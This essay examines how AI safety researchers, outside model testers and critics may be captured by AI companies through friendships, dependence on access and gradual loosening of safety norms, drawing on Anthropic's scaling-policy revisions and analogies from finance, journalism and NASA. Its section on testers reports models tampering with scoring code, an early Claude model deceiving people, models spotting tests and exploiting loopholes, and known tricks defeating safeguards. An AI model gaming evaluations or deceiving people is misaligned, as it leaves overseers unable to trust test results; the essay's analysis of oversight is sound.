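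Nobody appears to have published such a study of AI company staff. For a few individuals, published writing could show what they believed before they joined. Carlsmith, for instance, spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, much of it investigating the risks of AI, before moving to Anthropic. But people who publish their views at length may be unusually reluctant to abandon them.

Anthropic already collects some of the necessary kinds of data for other purposes. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asks employees when they started and how much they used AI a year earlier. Asking them to recall their old opinions would work badly, because people tend to remember their past views as closer to their present ones than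 they were. The survey also asks for employees' names, and few people would admit to serious doubts about their employer if they had to give their name. An outside researcher would therefore need to collect the answers and keep them from the company.

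## Friendships and family ties between the safety community and AI companies

Friends who work elsewhere might notice if an insider drifts towards her company's views, but in AI safety those friends may have worked at the same company, hope to work there, or be married to someone who does. Funders, non-profits and AI companies have recruited from the same small group of people for about a decade, so personal ties could influence outside critics as well as employees.

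### Ties on the public record

Many of Anthropic's early employees came from effective altruism, according to Nolan. This philanthropic movement uses evidence and reason to look for ways to do the most good, and its followers came to see AI as one of humanity's most neglected risks. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is the biggest funder of AI safety non-profits. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, provided most of the money for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving.

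Holden Karnofsky, who helped build Open Philanthropy, has some of the best-documented ties. In March 2017, when he was its executive director, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI. Under the arrangement, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and helped oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

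Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei later married, and she became president of Anthropic. In 2024 he left Open Philanthropy for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, to study which AI capabilities would be dangerous and what protections they would require. He was no longer much involved in grants and wanted to end any confusion about his role in them, especially given his marriage. A reader replied that the conflict of interest would be more alarming if he influenced national policy, and guessed that he might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if AI development paused.

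Karnofsky answered that his wife did not plan to sell all her shares, partly because they carried important voting rights. He added that selling the shares would make little difference, since he was married to Anthropic's president and could not claim to be impartial about the company. She had made a pledge, not legally binding, to donate 80 per cent of her Anthropic equity. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in early 2025.

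Karnofsky was probably right that selling the shares would not remove the conflict. His disclosure gives readers a reason to discount his opinions, but they can't tell from it by how much. He also said that the world would pause AI development if the decision were his, and that nearly everything he advocated would tend to reduce the value of his wife's shares. Even if both statements are true, he could still be biased, because a regulation can cost a company money but far less than a pause would.

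Carlsmith also moved to Anthropic from Open Philanthropy, where he had led the team that examined the beliefs behind its priorities. Former colleagues who now assess Anthropic's work may be judging work done by a friend.

Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's earliest investors and attended its board meetings as a non-voting observer, according to a *New York Times* article quoted by Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. In early 2025 he and Tuna transferred their stake, now worth billions of dollars, to a non-profit so that they would not personally profit from it. Their spokesman declined to name the non-profit. Moskovitz said that the couple had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and every other leading AI company should slow down.

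The transfer removed the couple's personal profit, but safety groups might still hesitate to criticize a company that their main funder helped to start, even if he would welcome the criticism. That problem could grow as Anthropic's founders and staff give away their shares. Researchers could look for this problem by checking whether groups that call for binding limits on AI companies raise less money than similar groups that don't.

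### How friendship can bias judgement

Kwak argued that bank regulators find it harder to act against people they know. One reason may be cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that seem to conflict. Suppose Marta's friend Tom works on a model that she thinks could help someone start an epidemic. She knows Tom is kind and careful, so the thought that he is doing something terrible makes her uncomfortable. She could resolve the conflict by deciding the model is less dangerous than she thought. She could instead accept that kind, careful people sometimes do dangerous work, but that may be harder to believe about a friend.

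Because Marta knows Tom, she can judge better than a stranger whether he would hide a bad test result. But knowing he is honest doesn't help her much in judging whether the test was any good, or whether his bosses would act on the result.

Social ties can also discourage criticism. If Marta publicly calls Tom's company reckless, she may lose his friendship, a co-author and invitations to the parties where people in her field hear about jobs. If she keeps quiet for these reasons, she is constrained rather than captured, but other people could take her silence to mean she has no objection.

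Friends can also make an argument seem better supported than it is. Suppose Marta thinks a release is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and five friends tell her it is safe. If each friend has checked independently and is twice as likely to say this when the release is safe as when it is dangerous, the odds that it is safe rise to 32 to 1, or about 97 per cent. If all five are repeating what one colleague told them, the odds are only 2 to 1, or about 67 per cent. Marta may not know that her friends share a source, and they may not remember where they heard the argument.

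### Evidence from company boards

In *It Pays to Have Friends* (2009), the economists Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim studied how social ties affect company directors, who are supposed to supervise the chief executive. Directors usually count as independent if they have no financial or family ties to the company or its chief executive, even if they are friends with the chief executive. Hwang and Kim recorded what directors and chief executives at large American companies had in common between 1996 and 2005, such as a university, a home region, military service or an acquaintance. They counted a director as socially tied to the chief executive if the two shared at least two such connections.

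Hwang and Kim found that 87 per cent of boards were independent by the usual definition, but only 62 per cent when they also took social ties into account. Boards that were independent in both senses paid their chief executives less than boards that met only the usual definition. They also linked pay more closely to the company's performance, and their decisions to replace a chief executive depended more on performance.

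This is better evidence of leniency than the Dutch survey of financial supervisors, because it measures what boards did rather than how well supervisors thought they were doing their jobs. But it doesn't prove that friendship caused the leniency. A powerful chief executive might both fill the board with people of a similar background and get higher pay. The study also measured the conditions in which friendships form more than friendship itself, since two people who attended the same university may never have met.

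If the result carries over to AI, the usual conflict-of-interest checks would miss many relevant ties. A safety researcher who owns no shares and has no relatives at Anthropic would look independent, even if she had spent years in the same movement, workplace and group of friends as its staff.

### Does contact with companies sharpen or soften a critic?

Buck Shlegeris, of the safety non-profit Redwood Research, defended working closely with AI companies in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025). He contrasted "radicals", who campaign for costly restrictions on AI, with "moderates" like himself, who try to persuade companies to adopt relatively cheap protections. He agreed that contact with company staff can make moderates too friendly to the companies, but thought it also had a huge advantage, because the staff know the subject well and will notice a bad argument. He argued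 that campaigners who address the public can get away with more mistakes and have more reason to sound certain.

Shlegeris qualified his claim. He works outside the companies and thinks working inside them carries substantial risks for a person's judgement. He also wrote that the advantage was not a strong reason to think moderates had the right overall strategy.

One reader replied that friendliness has very large effects of its own and seemed to be the most fundamental force behind regulatory capture. The reader compared this to US Supreme Court justices appointed by Republican presidents, who tend to move left as they age, possibly because their friends in Washington are liberal. Money and promotion are unlikely to explain the change, because justices have jobs for life. But the change may also come from what they learn over decades of hearing cases.

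Another participant answered that moderates mostly deal with the companies' safety researchers, who generally aren't doing anything bad. The first reader accepted that this reduced the problem. These contacts may still give a moderate too high an opinion of the company, since she could meet many thoughtful safety researchers without learning how often their bosses overrule them.

An expert audience can also miss mistakes that it shares with the writer. If Shlegeris misdescribes how companies train their models, their staff will tell him, but they are less likely to challenge a shared assumption, such as that the company will and should keep building more capable models. In the discussion of the post, one critic compared its argument to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Questions about cheap protections may be easier to answer well than the question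 of whether to stop AI development, but they are not necessarily more important.

Critics can also influence companies. When a reader asked whether talking to company staff had achieved anything, the main example given was that companies now research AI control, a set of methods for preventing harm even from a model that is trying to cause it, and to some extent plan to use it. But one opponent of taking jobs at AI companies predicted that, at best, about one in ten safety researchers who took such jobs would stay independent enough to be useful, and that the rest would make their friends less willing to oppose the companies. Others replied that friends influence insiders too, and could agree to watch them for signs of capture. Nobody in that exchange had data on how often insiders influence their friends this way, or how often friends influence insiders.

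### Pressure among outside critics

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, thought that moderates' social circles distorted their beliefs. He cited two Open Philanthropy reports, one that gave a median date of about 2050 for human-level AI and another, by Carlsmith, that put the risk of catastrophe at 5 per cent. He considered both estimates absurd and blamed "pleasant hanging-out forces", meaning the social rewards for sounding reasonable to friends.

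Yudkowsky had misdescribed one of Carlsmith's assumptions and accepted a correction. Other commenters objected that two examples prove little, and that a forecast can seem obviously wrong only in hindsight. Even if he was right about the cause, the pressure he described came from a funder and its friends, so it could have arisen without any contact with an AI company.

Outside critics also want to please their friends. Shlegeris thought that people who work on radical policy change often seem to argue to defend their side, and can become "big fish in a small pond". A commenter gave the example of a reader who was unsure about the danger from AI, then heard Yudkowsky say that he had been right and that it had been obvious all along. The reader might become much more confident without learning anything that would have helped him predict the outcome. If he then repeats the view to his friends,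 they can come to believe that there is a consensus, even though the confidence came from one man.

A campaigner outside the AI companies who decided that a company's safety plan was good might also lose friends, and perhaps her job. She has much less money at stake than an early Anthropic employee, but her social incentives may be just as strong.

### The open break of 2026

For most of Anthropic's history, people who worked on AI safety were among its closest allies, but several prominent ones turned against it in the months before it went public. Jacob Coxon resigned in September, and on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

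The day before, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, had published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The coalition said that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused the company of racing to build AI that can improve itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that served its own interests. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) criticised what it called a disconnect between the company's branding and its conduct.

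More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Some had ties to the people they were criticising. Geoffrey Irving had written a paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano when all three worked at OpenAI. The Center for AI Safety had received grants from Open Philanthropy, whose main funder had invested in Anthropic. These cases are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the thesis, that close ties prevent people from criticising a company.

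Ties could still make criticism rarer. Suppose 200 safety researchers are equally worried about Anthropic, and half of them have close friends there. If 40 of the researchers without friends at the company sign a statement against it, but only 10 of those with friends there do, both groups include public critics, but friendship may have reduced the number of signatures in the second group by three-quarters. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. The list of signatories isn't enough to make one, because it doesn't show who refused to sign or what they privately believed.

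Many of the signatories also had no obvious ties to lose. They included mathematicians, novelists and leaders of groups that had campaigned for years for a pause in AI development. Others may have had interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. Constantin (2026) points out in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signatories even included accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. Such a varied group is unlikely to have taken its opinion from the same friends. But they may have had different reasons for signing, so their signatures are not 1,000 independent judgements that Anthropic's models are dangerous.

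Friendship might also have delayed the break. The Center for AI Safety complained that in February 2026 Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause on its own if necessary. Critics who had trusted those commitments then had a new reason to object, so loyalty may not explain their earlier silence. Dated private messages or forecasts could show whether they had had the same doubts for years.

Moskovitz's statement was milder than the coalition's. He asked the whole industry to slow down, without calling Anthropic unsafe or reckless. His long connection with the company may have softened his criticism. Or he may have thought that its competitors were as much to blame and that a slowdown by one company would achieve little.

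The break could make some kinds of capture more likely. If insiders stop seeing friends who consider their company reckless, they will hear fewer objections from people they trust, and their critics will hear less about what happens inside the company.

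## Dependence on access

People who study AI companies from outside often need something from them, such as access to an unreleased model, an interview or an answer to a technical question. Access dependence means relying on an institution for information or contact that it can withdraw if displeased. It can influence even people who own no shares in a company and have no friends there.

*Preventing Economists' Capture* (Zingales 2014) describes the same problem among regulators, who need information that the industry holds. Unless the law forces companies to disclose it, regulators have to bargain for it. Usually nobody states the bargain, but each side knows that the other could stop cooperating. When the Roosevelt administration was drafting the US securities laws of 1933 and 1934, it needed a lot of information quickly, and the established investment banks supplied it. In return, they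 gained some influence over the laws, and a Senate investigation of Wall Street left them largely alone.

### When silence pays

Suppose Priya runs a small non-profit that tests an AI company's models before release. The company gives her early access to one model a year, and each year's access is worth $50,000 to her in grants and reputation. She values each future year's access at 80 per cent of the previous year's, partly because the arrangement might end anyway. Her future access is therefore worth V = 50,000 × (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …) = $200,000.

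This year she finds something embarrassing to the company. Publishing it would be worth B to her, but would add a probability p that the company drops her. If she keeps quiet, she expects future access worth V. If she publishes, she expects B + (1 − p)V. She therefore does better by keeping quiet when pV > B, that is, when the expected loss of access exceeds the value of publishing. If V is $200,000, B is $30,000 and p is 25 per cent, publishing would cost her $50,000 in expected access, which is more than the $30,000 she would gain.

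Competition among sources weakens the pressure to stay silent. If another company's models could replace 60 per cent of what she would lose, publishing would cost her only 0.25 × 0.4 × $200,000 = $20,000, and she should publish. Competition among testers can have the opposite effect, because the company can drop her more easily if ten other groups want her place. If that raises p to 50 per cent, her expected loss is $40,000 and she again does better to stay silent. But rivals may also discover the flaw, and she would look careless if they published it first.

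The company may need Priya too. Her approval is worth little if everyone knows she never criticises the company, so dropping her for an honest report could damage its reputation.

Priya's motives need not be selfish. She could count the harm that her future tests might prevent as part of V, and decide that keeping her access is worth more to the public than one critical report. She may be right, particularly if the flaw is minor and the company fixes it. But she could make the same argument every year, in which case the public would never benefit from her willingness to speak.

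### Stock analysts and the fair-disclosure rule

Stock analysts forecast companies' earnings and advise investors on whether to buy the companies' shares. Analysts make better forecasts if managers talk to them. According to the University of Washington's *Stock analysts likely punished for unfavorable recommendations* (2006), managers could punish a critical analyst by refusing to return calls, cancelling meetings or ignoring the analyst's questions on conference calls.

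Researchers can't listen to those private conversations, so Chen and Matsumoto (2006), in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*, looked for their effects. They examined about 20,000 recommendations from September 1993 to June 2002 and compared the accuracy of each analyst's earnings forecasts, relative to other analysts', before and after a recommendation. If managers rewarded praise with information, an analyst's relative accuracy should have improved after a favourable recommendation. It did improve more after favourable recommendations than after unfavourable ones.

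In October 2000, a US rule called Regulation Fair Disclosure began to prohibit public companies from giving important information only to selected analysts. Chen and Matsumoto found an advantage for favourable analysts before the rule but not after it. This is consistent with managers having traded information for praise and the rule making that harder. However, their data cover about seven years before the rule and less than two after, so they could have missed a smaller advantage that remained.

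Other researchers disagree about how much the rule achieved. Green, Jame and colleagues (2015) cite a literature review that concluded the rule had largely eliminated the benefits of access to management. But *Access to Management and the Informativeness of Analyst Research* (2014) found that brokers who hosted investor conferences for a company still produced more accurate and timely forecasts about that company than other brokers did. A rule can stop managers from privately giving earnings figures to favoured analysts while still leaving some meetings with managers useful.

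Analysts can also use sources that managers don't control. *Seeking Out Non-Public Information* (Klein, Li and Zhang, 2020) studied healthcare analysts who used freedom-of-information requests to get factory inspection records, complaints and drug applications from the US Food and Drug Administration. Over the following year, the shares they recommended buying earned higher returns and those they recommended selling earned lower ones. In Priya's terms, such records replace some of what a displeased company could take away.

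### Reporters and their sources

Financial reporters similarly depend on managers for access. The economists Alexander Dyck and Luigi Zingales argued in 2003 that reporters may feel obliged to repay access with favourable coverage. In *Meet the press* (2022), Call, Emett and colleagues surveyed 462 financial journalists and found that they routinely used private phone calls with managers. The journalists said that one of their most important aims was to hold companies to account, but they often suffered negative consequences for unfavourable articles.

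Xu (2024), in *News Bias in Financial Journalists' Social Networks*, tested whether reporters with ties to a company write about it more gently. He compared *Wall Street Journal* and *Financial Times* articles within each of 651 mergers and acquisitions that both papers covered between 1997 and 2016, so that a reporter would not look biased merely because editors had assigned her better deals. He counted a reporter as having a working relationship with the buyer if she had covered it at least twice in the previous year.

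Reporters with a working relationship used about 37 per cent fewer negative words. Since negative words made up only about 1.4 per cent of a typical article, this meant about three fewer in a 600-word story. Xu also studied deals announced shortly after a connected reporter had left for another paper, a move the company could hardly have arranged, and found a smaller difference.

The buyer's share price rose on the day a connected reporter's article came out, but the gain had disappeared after 40 trading days, which suggests that the articles had made investors too optimistic. If connected reporters had been gentler because they knew more, the gain should have lasted. Access could explain the gentler tone, but Xu points out that friendship or a shared outlook could too.

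Access also benefits readers. In *The Hidden Face of the Media*, Li (2015) examined 296,497 *Wall Street Journal* articles and found that experienced and reputable journalists relied more on managers as sources and that their articles revealed more about companies' future earnings. Readers also seem to value credibility. According to Talking Biz News, Dyck and Zingales found that share prices react more strongly to earnings news when a more credible outlet reports it. A reporter known for flattery would therefore lose some influence, which gives reporters a reason to publish criticism.

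The best-known newspaper apology for relying on sources fits the model less well. In *The Times and Iraq* (May 2004), the *New York Times* admitted that some of its reporting on Iraq's supposed weapons had not been rigorous enough. Many of the flawed articles relied on Iraqi exiles who wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and American officials had often confirmed the exiles' stories. One front-page article in September 2002 reported that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes to make nuclear fuel. Hints that the tubes might be unsuitable appeared 1,700 words into the 3,600-word article.

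The editors blamed a rush for scoops and too little scepticism, but did not say that anyone had traded coverage for access. Four days later, the paper's public editor, Daniel Okrent, came closer to that charge in *Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2004). He warned that cultivating a source can mean giving them "a free pass", and criticised reporters who protect their sources from unfriendly reporting by colleagues. Okrent also thought that the wish to be first had overridden caution. Competition may therefore encourage reporters to publish more without making them check their work more carefully.

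Reporters who cover AI companies can also lose access. Karen Hao spent three days at OpenAI's offices in 2019 for an *MIT Technology Review* profile that described a company more secretive and competitive than its public image suggested. After the profile appeared in 2020, OpenAI refused to speak to her for three years. She still wrote a book about the company, using interviews with more than 90 of its current and former employees and executives as an alternative to access through the company. Few reporters have the time to develop that many contacts, and OpenAI's old exit agreements discouraged former staff from criticising it.

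### The terms on which outsiders test AI models

Outside testers of AI models include METR, a non-profit that measures what models can do without human help, and Apollo Research, which looks for signs that a model deceives its users or developers. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also test models. Few laws entitle any of them to see a model before release. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law.

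METR has published some of the terms on which it works with AI companies. In 2025 it said that the companies did not pay it for evaluations but gave it free access to models and computing credits. METR had three weeks to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini before their release in April 2025, which it called a relatively short time. That month the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days.

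OpenAI gave METR more help with GPT-5, released in August 2025. It let METR see the model's written reasoning and answered a list of questions about how it had developed the model. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR disclosed the approval requirement and said it had not applied to its other published reports. A company has a legitimate reason to remove trade secrets, but readers can't tell whether it removed anything else.

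A right to publish would not fully protect a tester's independence. *A Business Historian's Thoughts on Zingales's "Preventing Economists' Capture"* quotes an interview in which Zingales said that the best researchers make sure companies can't block their results, but that a "very subtle quid pro quo" remains. A tester could keep full control of her report and still avoid proposing the tests most likely to embarrass the company.

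Short deadlines have also become riskier. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. A tester who needs another month to rule this out may have to request it from a company that wants to release the model next week.

Government institutes are publicly funded, but they still need companies to give them access to models. In April 2024 *Politico* reported that most leading companies had not yet let the UK institute test models before release, although they had agreed to such testing at a summit five months earlier. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give the US institute access to major new models before and after release. An institute that tests by agreement is more like Priya than like a bank examiner, who can demand documents. Its staff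 may also hope to work for a company later, but that would affect them even if the law guaranteed access.

Once a company has released a model, anyone can buy access and test it. This makes testers less dependent on the company, much as public share prices let economists study companies without asking for confidential data. But these tests come too late to inform the decision to release the model, and paying customers may not be able to see its full reasoning or use it without its safeguards.

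### What happened after embarrassing findings

In at least three cases, testers published awkward findings and kept their access. METR reported that o3 cheated in 1 to 2 per cent of its attempts at tasks, sometimes by tampering with the code that scored its work. Four months later, OpenAI gave METR more information about GPT-5 than it had given about o3. In May 2025, Apollo advised against releasing an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 because it deceived people so often. Anthropic published the advice with its account of how it had since changed the model, and Apollo tested another Claude model that September. In November 2024, the US institute reported that publicly known tricks usually got around the protections built into a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic continued to work with both governments' institutes.

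These cases are evidence against the view that companies drop any tester who embarrasses them. They would give Priya a reason to lower her estimate of p. But the findings also helped the companies, which could fix the flaws and show that they welcomed scrutiny. None of the testers said that a company should stop building more powerful models, a recommendation that would threaten its business far more than these findings.

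The lack of a public case in which an AI company dropped a critical tester is weak evidence that companies tolerate criticism. If every tester benefits from staying silent, none will publish serious criticism, and the company will never have to punish anyone. A company can also penalize a tester without ending the arrangement, by offering one week of access instead of three or by inviting a different group next time. To detect this, outsiders would need to know what each tester asked for and what the company refused.

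### What testers publish and what they believe

If Priya suppresses a finding but still believes it, she is constrained rather than captured. Stock analysts' public recommendations can likewise differ widely from their private opinions. Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu (2022) studied cases in China in which analysts told the public to buy a share while fund managers connected to them sold it. The managers were more likely to vote for these analysts in a "star analyst" competition, which suggests that the analysts had privately given them better advice. The analysts were probably trying to please clients rather than the companies they covered.

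Withholding criticism also makes a tester's favourable reports less informative. Suppose 30 of every 100 models have a serious flaw and testers find every one. If they always published their findings, a report without criticism would mean the model had no serious flaw. If they suppress half of these findings, 85 models get a report without criticism and 15 of those are flawed. The risk for a model with such a report is then about 18 per cent, but a reader who doesn't know about the suppression will put it at zero.

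Access can also distort what the tester herself believes. A company that chooses which documents she sees can mislead her even if she weighs them perfectly, as the exiles misled reporters who could not easily check their stories. She may also come to believe her own softened wording. Moore and colleagues suggested that this can happen to people who argue for one side even when they aren't paid for it. If they are right, refusing a company's money would not protect a tester who still softens her reports to keep her access.

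*Toward a taxonomy of media capture* (Stiglitz, 2015) lists cognitive capture separately from ownership, financial incentives and censorship, and the remedies differ too. A legal right to test models would let Priya publish what she already believes, but it wouldn't restore her judgement if that had already shifted. Here too, researchers could distinguish the two problems by collecting testers' private estimates before a company reviewed their reports. If testers who depended heavily on a company gave lower estimates than independent testers with the same evidence, access would probably have changed what they believed.

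## Gradual loosening of safety norms

A tester who softens one report may find the next one easier to soften, and a whole organisation can loosen its standards in the same way. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to treat repeated departures from its own standard as acceptable. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) uses the idea to explain how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

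### Challenger and Columbia

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers assumed that hot gas would never damage the rings. In November 1981, after the second shuttle flight, engineers found that gas had eroded one ring by about 0.05 inches. Over the next few years, they calculated that erosion could go no deeper than about 0.09 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring with slightly more damage than that still sealed. Each joint also had a second ring as a backup. NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, decided that some erosion was an acceptable risk.

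Vaughan found that for years engineers repeatedly noticed anomalies, acknowledged that they might be dangerous, analysed them and formally accepted the risk. When the next shuttle returned safely, the engineers came to expect the damage they had accepted, so only something worse would count as a warning. On a flight in April 1985, a primary ring failed to seal and gas reached its backup. NASA formally restricted launches, then waived the restriction for every flight that followed.

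The shuttle programme's 24 safe flights before the Challenger disaster were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If each launch had a 4 per cent chance of ending in disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still be 0.96²⁴, or about 38 per cent.

The night before that flight, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting for warmer weather, because cold rubber seals more slowly. NASA managers challenged their data, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. Vaughan argued that the managers had followed NASA's procedures at every step, and that those procedures let them accept a documented risk. In her view, after years of accepting erosion, they sincerely thought the engineers' incomplete data on cold weather was too weak to stop a launch. Many other people concluded that the managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule.

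Not everyone had come to accept the damage. Six months before the launch, Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had warned his managers in writing that a failed joint could kill a crew. He was constrained rather than captured, because he still saw the danger but could not stop the launch.

NASA repeated the pattern with the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its way back to Earth in February 2003, killing another seven people. A piece of insulating foam had fallen off the fuel tank during launch and hit the wing. The shuttle's design requirements did not allow debris to hit it, but the official inquiry, to which Vaughan contributed, found that foam had come off on more than 80 per cent of the flights with usable photographs. Engineers had come to see foam damage as a maintenance problem. By then NASA had spent years studying the Challenger disaster, so knowing about the pattern was evidently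 not enough to prevent it.

Both inquiries started from a disaster and worked backwards. Organisations also accept many anomalies that never hurt anyone, and researchers rarely study those. The two cases show how a standard can slip without anyone deciding to lower it, but not how often accepting an anomaly is a mistake.

### Gradual and sudden change

In *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* (2009), Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman tested whether people are slower to object when a standard slips gradually. Participants played auditors who decided, over 16 rounds, whether to approve other people's estimates of the money in jars of pennies. They earned a share of every estimate they approved but risked a fine for approving an exaggerated one. Some participants saw the estimates rise gradually, and others saw them jump to the same inflated level. Those who saw the gradual rise were about twice as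 likely to approve the inflated estimates.

Harvard later found that Gino had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies, and revoked her tenure in 2025. The findings did not concern this experiment, but its result needs support from other researchers. David Welsh and colleagues provided some in 2015, reporting that people cheated more when the rewards for cheating grew in steps than when a large reward appeared suddenly. Both studies lasted minutes and involved small sums, so they are weak evidence of how a professional responds over several years.

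Small steps can add up quickly if people compare each new rule only with the last one. Suppose Marta joins a company that tolerates a 1 per cent risk of serious harm from a release, and she accepts any revision that raises the current figure by no more than a quarter. After eight revisions of that size, the company would tolerate a risk of about 6 per cent, which she might have refused on her first day.

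### Four ways to end up with a looser rule

Suppose an AI company promised to test every model for three months before release, and five years later it tests for one. Its leaders may be breaking the promise, knowing that three months is still the rule. They may have revised the rule openly after finding that the last two months of testing never uncovered anything. Or they may still think three months is right but believe the company can't wait that long while competitors release models. If the cause is normalization, the team may have released one model after eleven weeks because of a holiday and the next after ten because nothing had gone wrong, and continued this way until it sincerely regarded a month as thorough.

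Normalization is a form of capture because habit and convenience have shifted the team's judgement without good evidence. The other explanations don't require a change in how dangerous people think the models are. But they can overlap with normalization, since someone who wants an earlier release may be too easily persuaded that the old rule was mistaken. It helps to know whether the company announced the change, and whether its reason concerned the danger or the company's circumstances.

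### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which required stricter protections for more capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's statement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models' capabilities advanced faster than its protections. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to define the tests for each new level before training models at the previous one. The company said it could imagine substantially loosening these restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

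Anthropic replaced several fixed rules with more flexible ones in October 2024. It had promised to test its models every three months, but after finishing its latest tests three days late, it extended the interval to six months. Anthropic (2026) reports the missed deadline and explains that the shorter interval had led to rushed, lower-quality tests. Anthropic missed its own standard and then relaxed it, as NASA did with the O-rings, but unlike NASA it changed the rule in public and gave a reason that outsiders could assess.

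Anthropic was less open about other changes. It removed two promises from the policy, one to plan for a pause and one to define tests in advance. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes eleven changes made that October but does not mention either removal. In March 2025, Anthropic acknowledged dropping the promise about tests and said that keeping it would add "unnecessary complexity". Critics concluded that the company was quietly weakening its commitments. The October revision also tightened the policy in places, for example by adding a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research.

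In October 2024, Anthropic also broadened its exception for competition, which no longer required a rogue state or an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic said it might lower its own protections if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because it would then add little to the total risk. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

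In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed what its ASL-3 protections had to cover, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model to launch with them. Previously, the protections had to stop all insiders from stealing a model except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new exception covered all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of people tricking the model into helping them, not from the few employees able to steal it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought the change might significantly reduce the required security. Anthropic's argument may be right, but loosening a requirement so soon before having to meet it invites suspicion.

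### The February 2026 rewrite

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that unconditional commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the more demanding industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

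The stated reason is a collective action problem, in which each company would be better off if all were careful but none gains much by being careful alone. Anthropic argues in the policy that if it paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

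Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. Its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. For instance, models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that didn't prove they could help someone make a weapon. By the time a long laboratory study was complete, more powerful models were available. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and it expected to need some protections that no single company could provide. The research organisation RAND had concluded that defending a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

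Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. The first is when it has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The second is when all its close competitors have strong protections and its own are worse. Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the pressure to continue is greatest. The first case may also be rare, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

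The Center for AI Safety and other critics saw the rewrite as a broken promise. Anthropic still thinks the whole industry should meet the stricter standard, so by its own account it was preparing to yield to competitors. It also writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", which means it gave up the commitment before competition had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind.

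Normalization fits the rewrite less well. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but rejected this because it would have undermined the policy's purpose. NASA's managers did something closer to that when they widened the range of acceptable damage. Anthropic also says it applied the stricter protections when tests were ambiguous, whereas NASA's managers let the launch go ahead because the engineers could not prove it was dangerous.

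The rewrite also added obligations. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and in some cases have outsiders review it. Reviewers may not have relatives, partners or housemates at the company. If executives justify going ahead largely by citing risks that other companies already create, the board and the company's trust must approve the report.

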